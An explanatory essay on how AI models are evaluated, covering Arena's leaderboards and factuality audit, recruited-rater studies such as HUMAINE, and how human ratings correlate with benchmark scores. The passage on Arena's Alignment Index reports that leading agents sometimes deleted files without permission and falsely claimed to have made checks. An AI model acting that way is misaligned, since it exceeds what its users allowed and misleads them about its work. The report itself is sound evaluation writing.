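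Arena runs separate leaderboards for different kinds of work, and some show much larger gaps between models. In the same September week, first and tenth place were 15 points apart on the text leaderboard and 172 points apart on the leaderboard for building websites. A 172-point lead is enough for the first model to win 73% of battles against the tenth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first for websites, but the top 15 on the November text leaderboard included no OpenAI model. Scores from different leaderboards, such as GPT-6 Astra's 1797 for websites and Fable 5's 1507 for text, can't be compared directly because they come from different battles against different sets of opponents.

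### When both answers are bad

A relative score doesn't measure whether either answer was good. If every model on the site gave worse answers tomorrow but people's preferences between them stayed the same, no score would change. A quiz score does have a fixed zero, which means no correct answers. Voters can press "both are bad", but the Bradley–Terry model can't represent that judgment, so analysts must count the vote as a tie or leave it out.

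This doesn't matter much to someone choosing between two models, who mainly needs to know which is better. But a housing charity deciding whether to let any model write to landlords needs to know how often the letters will be wrong, which a 50-point lead doesn't show. Old models on the leaderboard offer a rough reference point. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 is now 307th of 427, so people who remember using it have some idea of what a rank near the top means, but they still don't know how often a top-ranked model makes mistakes.

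Arena has tried to measure one part of quality, factual accuracy, directly. In July 2026, it reported checking over 2 million claims from real battles. A program picks out claims that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. In text battles, 87% of the claims were true. Models made about five such claims per answer, which works out at roughly two false claims for every three answers.

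Users can now choose a ranking that combines the votes with this check. In each audited battle, the model whose claims are more likely to be true wins on factuality, and a wider margin counts for more. A model that makes no claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false, so a model could do well on factuality alone by refusing to say anything useful. Arena guards against this by giving factuality 25% of the weight and votes the other 75%.

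In the audit, Arena also found only a weak positive correlation between votes and accuracy, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as factuality was given more weight. OpenAI's models tended to rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's tended to fall or hold steady. Experts who checked the facts in a small early sample agreed with most of the voters' choices, which suggests that voters do notice some mistakes. But many voters are no better able than the thyroid patient to spot a false claim, and a long answer with many facts can win a vote because it looks thorough. The factuality ranking is an improvement, but users have to switch it on, and it relies on the judgment of AI systems instead of the people who asked the questions.

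### From single answers to whole jobs

As of November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes. Sources differ on the total for the whole site. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 10 million comparisons as of June, while AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* reports 82 million votes for the same month. The higher figure may include votes on images and video, as well as votes that don't count towards any ranking.

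Votes between two answers become impractical when a job takes hours, because few people would supervise two models building the same website over a hundred messages to choose between them. Arena therefore launched a leaderboard for agents in June 2026. Agents are models that use tools, such as web search and a command line, to carry out jobs with many steps. The user works with one agent, and the site never reveals which model is behind it. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks.

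The site assigns the model at random, so each model should get a similar mix of users and jobs. Arena can then compare the outcomes of one model's sessions with the average across models and treat the difference as the effect of the model. If users confirmed that a job was done in 62% of one model's tasks, against an average of 55%, the model's effect would be 7 points. The index averages four measures, which Arena (2026) lists as follows:

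- how often users confirm that the task is complete
- whether users praise the agent more than they complain
- how well the agent responds to corrections
- how reliably it runs commands

Whether a user confirmed that a job was finished is a better indicator of quality than whether one answer beat another. But the published index is also relative. It compares each model with the average model, so adding a strong model lowers the other models' scores. The first two measures also depend on users saying whether they are satisfied, and the users who do may not be typical.

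The results also depend on how Arena defines each measure. Until September 30, the measure for corrections covered only the reply after a correction, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. In October, Arena changed how it counts failed commands and began using an AI judge to identify them, which shifted many models' scores. Arena has to decide what counts as a good answer for much of the agent index, whereas users decide this when they vote.

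In October, Arena also introduced an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents do things their users would object to. It counts actions taken without permission, false claims about what the user said or did, and false claims that work is finished. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. According to Arena (2026), even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have made checks.

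### The labs that Arena ranks are its customers

Voting is free, and Arena earns its money by selling detailed evaluations to businesses and to the labs whose models it ranks. The service began in September 2025, and Constantin reports that by June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year. Customers pay for what they use, so that revenue may not recur. In October, investors put in another $200 million and valued the company at $3.1 billion.

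Labs also use the site to test unreleased models, which appear in battles under codenames. Arena publishes a model's score only if the lab releases the model and it meets Arena's rules. Arena also shares conversations with model providers, after removing details that would identify the user. The votes are useful for training as well as ranking. Arena used 5 million of them to train an open image model, FLUX.2-dev, which then reached second place on Arena's image leaderboard.

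When it announced the October investment, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Taking money from labs doesn't show that Arena favours any of them. Its customers compete with one another and would have little reason to pay for rankings that nobody trusted. But Arena also sets the rules, and changing them can move its customers up or down the rankings. It also has a competing product, Max, which chooses a model for each job and, according to Arena, matches the best models on the agent leaderboard at 37% lower cost.

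Outsiders can check part of this work. Arena, then called LMArena, released the code that turns votes into scores, and anyone can run it on the public votes to confirm that the formula works as described. But Arena publishes only some of its votes, so outsiders can't recalculate the current leaderboard from the full record or check which votes the company left out.

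## The case for planned studies with recruited raters

On Arena, users decide whether to vote, what to ask and when to stop. In planned studies, researchers recruit the raters, set rules for the tasks and choose the questions raters answer afterwards. Like Arena's operators, these researchers think a quiz leaves out most of what it is like to work with a model, but they doubt that an open vote captures that experience, because nobody knows whose opinions it reflects.

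Suppose people under 35 choose model A over model B 60% of the time, and people over 55 do so 40% of the time. On a site where 80% of voters are from the younger group and 20% from the older one, model A wins 56% of the votes. In a town with equal numbers of each, it would win 50%. More votes from the same mix would shrink the margin of error around 56% but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 50%. To correct the estimate for the town, researchers need to know which age group each voter belongs to.

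### Twenty minutes with each model

Guo, Ji and colleagues posted their Human-Centric Evaluation study of 20-minute research sessions in June 2025 and later revised it. The 82 postgraduate-trained raters came from eight fields, including law, medicine, biology and finance, and each worked with all four models. Some problems required them to synthesize existing literature, and others required new ideas. After each session, the raters gave nine marks covering problem-solving, information quality and interaction experience.

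These raters could judge things that most voters can't. A biologist who asks for a summary of work on a protein may notice that the model has left out a major paper or misdescribed a result. A rater also has time to object to an answer and see whether the next one is better. But 20 minutes isn't long enough to check every reference, so even the accuracy score is partly an impression.

Across 604 sessions with the four models, Grok-3 had the highest average score at 4.30, followed by Gemini-2.5 at 4.09, DeepSeek-R1 at 4.08 and o3-mini at 3.91. All four models are now old, so the ranking matters less than how reliably a study of this size can rank models.

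The original version, which covered 540 evaluations, also ranked Grok-3 first and o3-mini last, but its summary listed DeepSeek-R1 ahead of Gemini-2.5. Gemini-2.5 leads DeepSeek-R1 in the revised version, but the gap is too small to rank one above the other. Each model received roughly 1,360 marks, nine in each of about 151 sessions. If 14 of Gemini's marks had been one point lower, the two models would have tied.

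The results for separate fields are even less reliable, because each model averaged fewer than 20 sessions per field. If the average mark varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error on the gap between two models in one field is about 0.4 points. In law, o3-mini trailed the best model by 0.57 points, more than the margin of error, but law had the widest gap of the eight fields, and the widest of many gaps is usually partly due to chance. The researchers suggested Grok-3 for legal tasks and Gemini-2.5 for financial analysis, which I consider reasonable guesses.

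Across larger groups of sessions, Gemini-2.5 and o3-mini both scored about 0.2 points higher on problems that needed new ideas than on literature synthesis. Average scores were almost the same for sessions in Chinese (4.09) and English (4.10).

The researchers argue that objective tests often don't measure how people experience a model. This is plausible, but their study couldn't test it, because they didn't give the four models a quiz on the same problems. They also didn't use an outside measure of the quality of the research, such as an expert's count of invented references. AI judges did poorly at reproducing the human marks, but that doesn't show that the marks reflect quality. Some raters said that Grok-3's rhetorical questions and encouragement improved the experience, so its manner may partly explain its lead.

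### Removing the raters who disagree

The researchers also dropped raters whose marks had a correlation below 0.4 with those of the others. Such a rule is meant to catch careless raters, because the marks of someone who clicks at random will have a correlation near zero with everyone else's.

But a careful person with unusual taste can fail the same check. Suppose the other raters' averages match the published ones, and a historian who dislikes chatty answers gives Grok-3 a 3, the two middle models a 4 and o3-mini a 5. The historian's correlation with the group would be almost exactly -1, further below the threshold than the random clicker's. Raters in the study did differ in taste. In their feedback, some wanted long, comprehensive answers and others wanted short ones that left them to search for themselves.

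This kind of filter leaves a group of raters who agree with each other more than the full group recruited. If the filter removed real differences in taste, any agreement statistic calculated afterwards will be too high. The ranking may change too, and the simplest way to find out is to publish it with and without the excluded raters.

### What slow answers do to the marks

When people rate a finished product, they respond to its accuracy, tone and speed all at once. *QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025), led by Yijin Guo, who also led the Human-Centric Evaluation study, varied some of these qualities separately. The researchers wrote 54 questions and used GPT-4o to produce four answers to each. Each answer was either accurate or flawed, and either focused or padded.

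A program then displayed the answers as if a model were writing them live. It used three speeds, from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds per token, and paused for 3, 5 or 7 seconds at the start or partway through. An English answer of 350 characters has roughly 90 tokens, so it took about one second at the fastest speed and nine at the slowest, plus the pause. More than 70 Chinese and English speakers rated the answers from 1 to 5 for content, responsiveness and overall impression.

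People use such scales differently, so the researchers converted each mark into its distance from that rater's average, measured in that rater's standard deviations. If a generous rater averages 4.5 and a strict one averages 2.5, a 4 is below average for the first and above average for the second. The conversion makes their marks comparable, but it also removes any real difference in how satisfied the two people were.

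Accuracy had the largest effect on overall marks, followed by speed. Marks fell sharply at the slowest speed. Most raters tolerated a 3-second pause but not one of 5 or 7 seconds. Focused answers scored higher on average, though raters differed more about them. Overall marks correlated at 0.93 with marks for content and 0.47 with marks for responsiveness.

The order of these effects depends partly on the contrasts the researchers chose. They deliberately made the difference in accuracy large, but two leading models usually differ much less. In a comparison between such models, a few seconds of delay could easily matter more than accuracy. Raters in the Human-Centric Evaluation study complained about long waits when models used their extended reasoning and search modes, so a busy server on the day of a study could lower a model's ratings.

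This experiment also had a rule for removing raters who disagreed with the others, with a threshold of 0.5. This rule and a check for extreme marks removed 594 of 15,768 ratings, equivalent to 11 of the 292 sessions, so few people can have been affected. About 15 ratings remained for each combination of answer and delivery.

### A sample chosen by age, ethnicity and politics

Prolific's HUMAINE study was far larger but required much less of each participant. Petrova and colleagues let participants choose any topic and showed them two anonymous models side by side. After the conversation, participants picked the better model, or called a tie, in five categories: task performance; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; trust, ethics and safety; and overall winner. The median conversation lasted six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data.

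Each message from the user went to both models. Separate conversations would soon have diverged and become hard to compare. But a reply meant for one model can confuse the other. If only one model asks about the user's budget, the other also receives the message "£500" without having asked about it.

The researchers recruited people from 22 overlapping groups. Ten were in the US: three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations. The other twelve were in the UK, with five political parties instead of the three affiliations. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, belonged to three groups and could take part once for each. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Within each group, a program chose the pairs of models whose results were hardest to predict.

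HUMAINE checked effort instead of agreement. An AI model flagged one-word messages, repeated text and other signs that a participant wasn't trying, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings. This affected fewer than 1.6% of participants. This rule can misjudge people who write tersely, but it doesn't penalise anyone for preferring an unpopular model.

### How the scores handle ties and groups

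The study used an extended version of the Bradley–Terry formula that gives ties a probability of their own. Each model has a general score θ for each question, along with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. If u is the sum of a model's three adjustments, then A's advantage over B with a particular rater is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Dividing by √3 keeps three sets of adjustments from outweighing one. The chances of the three outcomes are then

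P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(B wins) = e^−η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

The number ν measures how readily people call a tie on that question. In HUMAINE, 10% of votes on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of votes on trust, ethics and safety. The table below uses values of ν that would produce those tie rates between equally good models, and an assumed advantage of 0.2 for A on both questions.

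| Question | ν | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall winner | 0.22 | 54% | 10% | 36% | 58.9% |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 3.71 | 21% | 65% | 14% | 53.5% |

In both rows, A wins 60% of the votes that aren't ties, but on trust only about a third of the votes help to show its lead because the rest are ties. The leaderboard adds up a model's expected share against each of the other 27 models, so the highest possible score is 27 and an average model gets 13.5.

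Recruiting similar numbers from every group gives small groups more influence than their share of the population, so the researchers corrected for this with census weights. Suppose a model's age adjustments are +0.30 for people under 35, −0.30 for people over 55 and zero for those in between. With equal weights, these average to zero. If the three groups, from youngest to oldest, make up 25%, 35% and 40% of the population, the weighted average is −0.045, which lowers the model's score by 0.026 after division by √3.

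Weighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers recorded. They did not stratify by gender, education or income. A 60-year-old who does paid studies online may also be more comfortable with chatbots than most 60-year-olds, and giving that person's vote more weight won't correct for this difference. Neither country's census records which party people support, so the political weights need another source.

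The formula also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. Petrova and colleagues tested this by looking at how often people in different combinations of groups called a tie. Effects specific to a combination explained 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics. In the US, these effects never shifted a tie rate by more than 2 percentage points. The largest shift in the UK was 8.5 points, but some combinations there had very few observations, including one with 26. The test is also indirect, because two groups can call ties equally often while preferring different models.

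### Different ages, different rankings

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on the overall question, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, but it ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. A version of DeepSeek V3 was second. The next few models had overlapping intervals, and many of the lower-ranked models were impossible to tell apart.

The models' ranking varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people.

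Part of any such shift is noise, particularly among closely matched models, where a small change in score can move a model several places. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so noise alone should have produced similar shifts for all three characteristics. The larger shift for age is therefore probably real. Participants over 55 also called more ties than those under 35 (12.5% of overall votes, compared with 9.7%).

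Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a follow-up with data up to June 2026, found that DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three or four places higher in the UK. It also reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge, which seems to conflict with those differences. But one measure behind that figure is how much people wrote in their optional comments, which is quite different from which model they preferred.

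Both findings can be true. Suppose half of all raters choose a model 55% of the time and the other half choose it 45% of the time. Which half a person belongs to explains only 1% of the variation in votes (0.05² divided by 0.25), so it barely helps predict that person's choice. But on Arena's text leaderboard in November, the gap between first place and fifteenth was equivalent to a 55% share of votes. A company choosing a chatbot for retired customers therefore has reason to look at the ranking for older people, even though many of those customers will disagree with it.

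### Five questions that mostly measure one opinion

In planned studies, researchers can also ask raters why they preferred an answer, but raters may not separate the qualities listed. In a study before HUMAINE, 514 Americans completed six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, using a different model for each. They then rated each model on 30 scales.

The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They began with five proposed qualities, but the estimated correlation between two of them, task effectiveness and reasoning, was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, and an estimate this high suggests that participants treated the two as one quality. The researchers settled on four groups of scales, which became HUMAINE's four specific questions.

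Even four may be too many, because in the follow-up Prolific found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation across the five answers. Participants seem to decide which model they like and then let that preference influence their other answers, which psychologists call a halo effect. The same could happen with nine scales after a 20-minute session, so nine marks shouldn't count as nine separate pieces of evidence.

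The separate questions still revealed trade-offs that a single overall vote would have hidden. In about 17% of the 48,864 votes with an overall winner, the rater preferred the losing model on at least one specific question. For example, someone might choose a friendlier answer while admitting that the other one did the job better. Raters with split preferences also said they were slightly less likely to use the winner again, at 4.27 out of 5 compared with 4.52 when the answers agreed.

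The question about trust, ethics and safety worked badly for a different reason. Most participants asked for information on subjects such as health, sport or cooking, and few of those conversations tested a model's ethics. The 65% tie rate could mean that the models were equally safe, or that participants had no basis for choosing between them. Petrova and colleagues suggest using conversations designed to raise sensitive or high-stakes questions.

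### Designing a new study

A housing charity that wants a model to help write letters to landlords first has to decide what raters should do. HUMAINE lets raters choose their own topics, which suits a general chatbot but leaves most specialist skills untested. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that fewer than 3% of conversations concerned technical assistance and that about four in ten votes on task performance were ties. Terra, one of the new OpenAI models, ranked 14th of 54 on task performance but 29th on communication style, and 27th overall. The charity would learn more by having raters test models on its own past cases, with the names removed.

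Another advantage of past cases is that the charity already knows which law applies and how each dispute ended, so it can check the letters for legal mistakes without relying on anyone's impression. But a caseworker handling an old case has less at stake than one with a worried tenant waiting. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed set of past cases for most of the study and let each caseworker bring one live problem.

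The charity should recruit people who will use the letters rather than a nationally representative sample. Caseworkers can judge whether a letter makes the right legal argument, and tenants whether they understand what they are signing. The charity should report the two groups' results separately, because an average would describe neither group. A product with users worldwide also needs raters from beyond the US and the UK. According to Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals*, the company's pool also includes people in the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, although HUMAINE's core study still covers only the US and the UK.

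Raters shouldn't know which model they are using. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) paired models with different descriptions and found that users' ratings reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. In the Human-Centric Evaluation study, comments about features such as DeepThink and DeepSearch suggest that some raters knew which product they were using. Showing every model through the same plain interface would prevent this, and would also let the charity record or equalise the delays.

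If the charity can afford it, every rater should judge every model on every case. Twenty caseworkers judging four models on ten cases would make 800 judgments. A strict caseworker or a difficult case then lowers all four models' marks equally. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) recommends this fully crossed design because it lets researchers estimate how much of the variation comes from the models, the questions and the raters. Each rater should see the models' answers to a case in random order, because someone who has already read three letters about a deposit will read the fourth differently.

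The charity can ask raters for pairwise comparisons, marks or both. Comparisons are easier when two letters are close in quality, but only marks can show that all four models are inadequate. Marks work better when each number has a concrete meaning, such as 4 for a letter that needs minor edits and 2 for one that the caseworker would rewrite. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges matched people best on a scale from 0 to 5, which is a reason to use that scale if the charity plans to use AI judges later. One overall question and two or three specific ones are probably enough, because the answers to HUMAINE's different questions were strongly correlated.

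Some raters should also see a few of the same letters again a week or two later. If their marks change a lot, their first marks were partly due to chance. Prolific has not yet run this kind of repeat test on HUMAINE, so it can't tell how much of the disagreement between participants comes from lasting taste rather than passing mood.

The charity should write down its rules for excluding raters before it sees any results, and base them on the raters' effort. It should also publish enough detail for others to repeat the study. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a large analysis of human evaluations of long texts, recorded whether researchers had justified the qualities they asked raters about, calculated the sample size in advance, printed the full instructions and described their raters. A charity with 20 caseworkers can cover all four in a few pages.

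## Do human rankings agree with test scores?

The housing charity could skip most of that work if test scores already showed which model its caseworkers would prefer. Several groups have checked this by correlating the same models' human ratings and test scores. The correlations for whole rankings range from slightly below zero to 0.97. Much of that variation comes from how many models each study compared and how far apart those models were.

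### Four models and 160 tests

Schaeffer and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 2 chat model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They collected replies from each model and from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to single prompts and in conversations of 3 to 15 turns. Paid raters compared each Llama reply with the GPT-3.5 version and marked their preference from 1 (strongly for Llama) to 7 (strongly for GPT-3.5). The 2,104 raters judged 11,291 single-prompt comparisons and 2,081 longer ones, with at least three raters for each comparison. The researchers averaged the marks for different kinds of request, which gave 55 human scores per model.

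The researchers also ran the four models on 160 tests, counting each MMLU subject as a separate test, and correlated every test with every human score. Most tests correlated strongly with most human scores. The nutrition section of MMLU was among the best predictors of raters' overall preferences.

Safety was an exception, as models with better test scores got worse human ratings on safety and on adversarial prompts, which try to draw out dishonest or harmful answers. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into bad answers, or that the safety tests may be poor. Ratings for two other categories, language assistance and open question answering, were uncorrelated with most tests. Language assistance should interest the charity because it includes requests such as making a blunt message about a parking space sound friendlier.

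### What four points can show

The study has 8,800 correlations, but each one comes from only four points. The usual check on whether a Pearson correlation r from n models could be chance is to calculate

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compare it with a threshold that depends on n. For four models the threshold is 4.30, which r reaches only at 0.95.

| Models compared | Smallest correlation that is significant at the 5% level |
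|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

With four models and two unrelated, normally distributed sets of scores, every value of r from -1 to 1 is equally likely, so a correlation above 0.8 would occur by chance one time in ten. Using ranks doesn't help, because four models can be ordered in only 24 ways. Two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24 and be exact opposites just as often. Even a perfect Spearman correlation is therefore not statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

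The large number of raters makes the four models' scores more precise, but it doesn't add more models to compare. The 8,800 correlations aren't separate pieces of evidence either, since they all reuse the same four models. With 160 tests, some test was bound to come out near the top, so I wouldn't read much into the success of the nutrition questions. I'd be just as cautious about the exceptions, because a category that looks uncorrelated across four models could be strongly correlated across forty.

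The researchers also report that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table of correlations. This would be true of any set of tests and ratings, because the study compared only four models. A correlation uses only each model's distance from a test's average score. The four distances must add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth, and the results can differ in at most three independent ways. With 40 models the limit would be 39, and finding only three dimensions would be a meaningful result.

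Finally, the researchers tried to predict human scores from test scores. They fitted a formula with about 150 inputs to three of the four models, used it to predict the fourth model's human scores, and repeated this for each model in turn. Most predictions were close, though the researchers warn against reading too much into so small a sample. Bigger models also usually do better, so simply guessing that the 34-billion-parameter model would score between the 13-billion and 70-billion ones would probably have worked fairly well too.

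The study gives good reason to think that, within one family, a much larger model tends to do better both on tests and with people. That may not hold when comparing rival companies' best models, which are similar in ability and were trained by different methods. Those methods may affect tone and test scores separately. The researchers chose the four Llama models partly because they shared a training method.

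### First with people, thirteenth on tests

The HUMAINE study is often a better guide to how rival products compare, because its 28 models came from many companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with the study's participants but 13th on HELM. Petrova and colleagues call this a dramatic disparity, but they didn't calculate a correlation between the two rankings.

Two rankings can agree almost perfectly even if one model's rank differs greatly between them. Suppose both lists contain the same 28 models in the same order, except that the model in 13th place on one list is first on the other. Twelve models then move down by one place. The sum of squared differences is 12² + 12 × 1², or 156, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 156/(28 × 783), or about 0.96. The real lists also contained different sets of models, and a model's rank depends on which other models are included.

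A different index of test scores gives Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly the same rank as HUMAINE's participants did. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)*, the June 2025 version ranked 2nd of the 120 models in Epoch's benchmark index when it came out. The gap between the model's 1st place in HUMAINE and 13th in HELM may therefore reflect which tests HELM includes and how it weights them, at least as much as any general difference between test scores and people's judgments.

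### Seven to thirteen models

Other studies have compared more than four models, though not many more. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) had people choose between anonymous answers from twelve models to 57 open questions in Estonian. Of these questions, 47 were translations and 10 were new ones about Estonia. A model's share of wins correlated at 0.86 with its accuracy on 1,614 multiple-choice questions from Estonian school exams, and at 0.80 with its score on a test in which models supply the word that fits a definition.

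Human rankings had a correlation of only 0.44 with scores on a test of summarising radio news. The test scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with one written by a person, but a good summary can use other words. Lillepalu and Alumäe suspect that this scoring method explains the low correlation, which seems right to me. Because this was a weak test of writing, the result is poor evidence that people's preferences differ from test scores in general.

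Agreement also depends on the language of the test. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, the average score on Basque tests had a Spearman correlation above 0.80 with people's votes on Basque answers. The average correlation was positive but not significant for English tests, and Spanish tests showed no correlation on average. Some English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations because models that had improved in Basque had become worse in other languages.

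*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) compared human ratings of voice assistants with their test scores. The study recruited 776 Americans through Prolific, and each spoke with one of seven models for ten minutes. Some chatted freely, while others had a goal, such as booking a flight. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.85 with their scores on 40 audio tasks containing nearly 16,000 examples.

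Two of the seven models, GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni, had the same benchmark score, 0.575, but people rated the first 4.98 and the second 4.21. With over 100 conversations for each model, the standard error of that gap is about 0.17 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Dissatisfied users mostly complained about how the models conversed. In their comments, 43% mentioned robotic speech and 9% mentioned poor speech recognition. Some of this has little to do with the underlying model, because a separate speech program voiced Qwen3-Omni's words, while GPT-4o-audio-preview produced its own voice.

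Gan and colleagues also trained a formula to predict the ratings from 100 selected test items, and its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the real ratings. But in each test, they had trained the formula on six of the seven models in the correlation. They acknowledge that this inflates the figure, so 0.98 doesn't show how accurate the formula would be for a new model.

*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025), an earlier study with a similar aim, sounds more pessimistic. It found that none of 20 audio tests ranked models exactly as users did. Exact agreement is a strict standard, because a single swap between two close models counts as failure. The best match was a test of guessing a speaker's age. Few people want an assistant to do this, and the test may have come first by luck.

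The strongest evidence of disagreement comes from programming. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a free code-editor add-on that shows programmers two suggested completions and counts accepting one as a vote for the model that wrote it. They collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people on ten models. Their ranking had Spearman correlations of 0.10, -0.15 and -0.10 with three coding benchmarks, but 0.62 with the coding ranking from Chatbot Arena, which some of the same researchers also built.

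The researchers attribute this to more realistic tasks. Programmers in an editor often need a few lines that fit between existing ones, whereas the benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained problems. General chat models were at first so bad at filling such gaps that the researchers had to devise a special way of prompting them. Their result could therefore reflect a difference between two kinds of coding as much as a difference between human votes and test scores. *BigCodeArena* (2025), another site for votes on code, found a milder version of the same pattern. Its ranking correlated at 0.43 with a coding benchmark and at 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes.

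All of these figures are uncertain, as approximate 95% confidence intervals show:

| Human ratings | Test | Models | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on Estonian answers | School exams | 12 | 0.86 | 0.57 to 0.96 |
| Votes on Estonian answers | News summaries | 12 | 0.44 | -0.18 to 0.81 |
| Ratings of voice assistants | 40 audio tasks | 7 | 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| Votes on code completions | Best-matching coding benchmark | 10 | 0.10 | -0.57 to 0.69 |

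The last interval is slightly too narrow if the benchmark covered only eight or nine of the ten models, as some did. The results from Estonian exams and code completions are both consistent with a true correlation of around 0.6, although that isn't the most likely value in either study.

Picking the test that best matches human rankings from among many makes the agreement look stronger than it is. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and Chatbot Arena scores across 13 models. But HotpotQA was the best match among the tests in the study, and a test picked this way usually matches less closely on a new set of models.

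### The same answers, with and without the key

Most of these studies used different questions for the human rankings and the tests, so a disagreement could come from the questions or from the way of judging. Remeli and Hardt avoided this problem by turning tests with answer keys into pairwise contests. They removed any answer options and had each model write its answer. A judge then saw two models' answers to the same question, without the key, and picked one. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

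| Test | Models | Pairs of models | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 66 | 4 (6%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 45 | 4 (8.9%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 351 | 26 (7.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 13 | 78 | 6 (7.7%) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 55 | 11 (20%) |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9 on the first four tests. SimpleQA was harder for the judge, a small OpenAI model that could answer only 4.9% of the test's questions correctly. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3, a model with more factual knowledge, cut the share of pairs in the wrong order from 20% to about 9%.

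This is good evidence that pairwise contests can reproduce a ranking by accuracy, but weaker evidence about human votes, because every judge was an AI model. The judges were also asked which answer they were more confident was correct, whereas Arena's voters pick the one they prefer. The two rankings might have differed more if Remeli and Hardt had asked people which reply they would rather receive.

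AI judges' rankings can also differ from people's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by having AI judges compare each one with a single reference model. The average Kendall correlation with Arena's human ranking was 0.48, so about 26% of model pairs were in the opposite order. The prompts differed from those Arena voters used, so the judges' preferences may explain only part of the gap.

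Some of the agreement between the contests and test scores arose because judges tended to reject answers that kept repeating themselves after the end. Less accurate models did this more, and leading models may rarely do it. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so judges couldn't choose between them on correctness. On BIG-Bench Hard, the repetition affected 98% of answers from a tiny Qwen model and none from GPT-4o. When the researchers added such repetition to one of two equally correct or equally wrong answers, its chance of being chosen fell from 65% to 29%. Repetition helps judges tell a tiny model from a large one, but it can't help them rank two models that both stop when they should.

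The researchers had also removed models until no two were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. They wanted the order by accuracy to be meaningful, but this also removed the hardest comparisons. To check the effect, they put the closely matched models back for GSM8K. This raised the number of models from 27 to 41, and the Kendall correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. That small drop is reassuring about the overall correlation, but 41 models make 820 pairs, most of them probably far apart in accuracy, so the correlation can stay high even if the contest orders the closest pairs little better than chance.

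### Why agreement falls among close models

The invented five-model example at the start showed how a single weak model can produce a high Pearson correlation. A wide range of ability among the models in a study also raises the correlation, though less abruptly.

Suppose a test and a panel of voters both pick up the same general ability, measured in points. Each method's score also contains something of its own, with a standard deviation of 3 points. For the test this might be a lucky choice of questions, and for the voters it might be a liking for warmth. If the two extra parts are unrelated and the standard deviation of ability among the models is σ, the expected correlation is

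σ² / (σ² + 3²)

| Standard deviation of ability among the models | Correlation between the two methods |
|---|---|
| 12 points | 0.94 |
| 6 points | 0.80 |
| 3 points | 0.50 |
| 2 points | 0.31 |

Every row uses the same test and voters, and only the choice of models differs. A researcher who includes everything from a tiny free model to the latest Claude might correctly report a correlation of 0.94, while one who includes only the leading models might correctly report 0.31.

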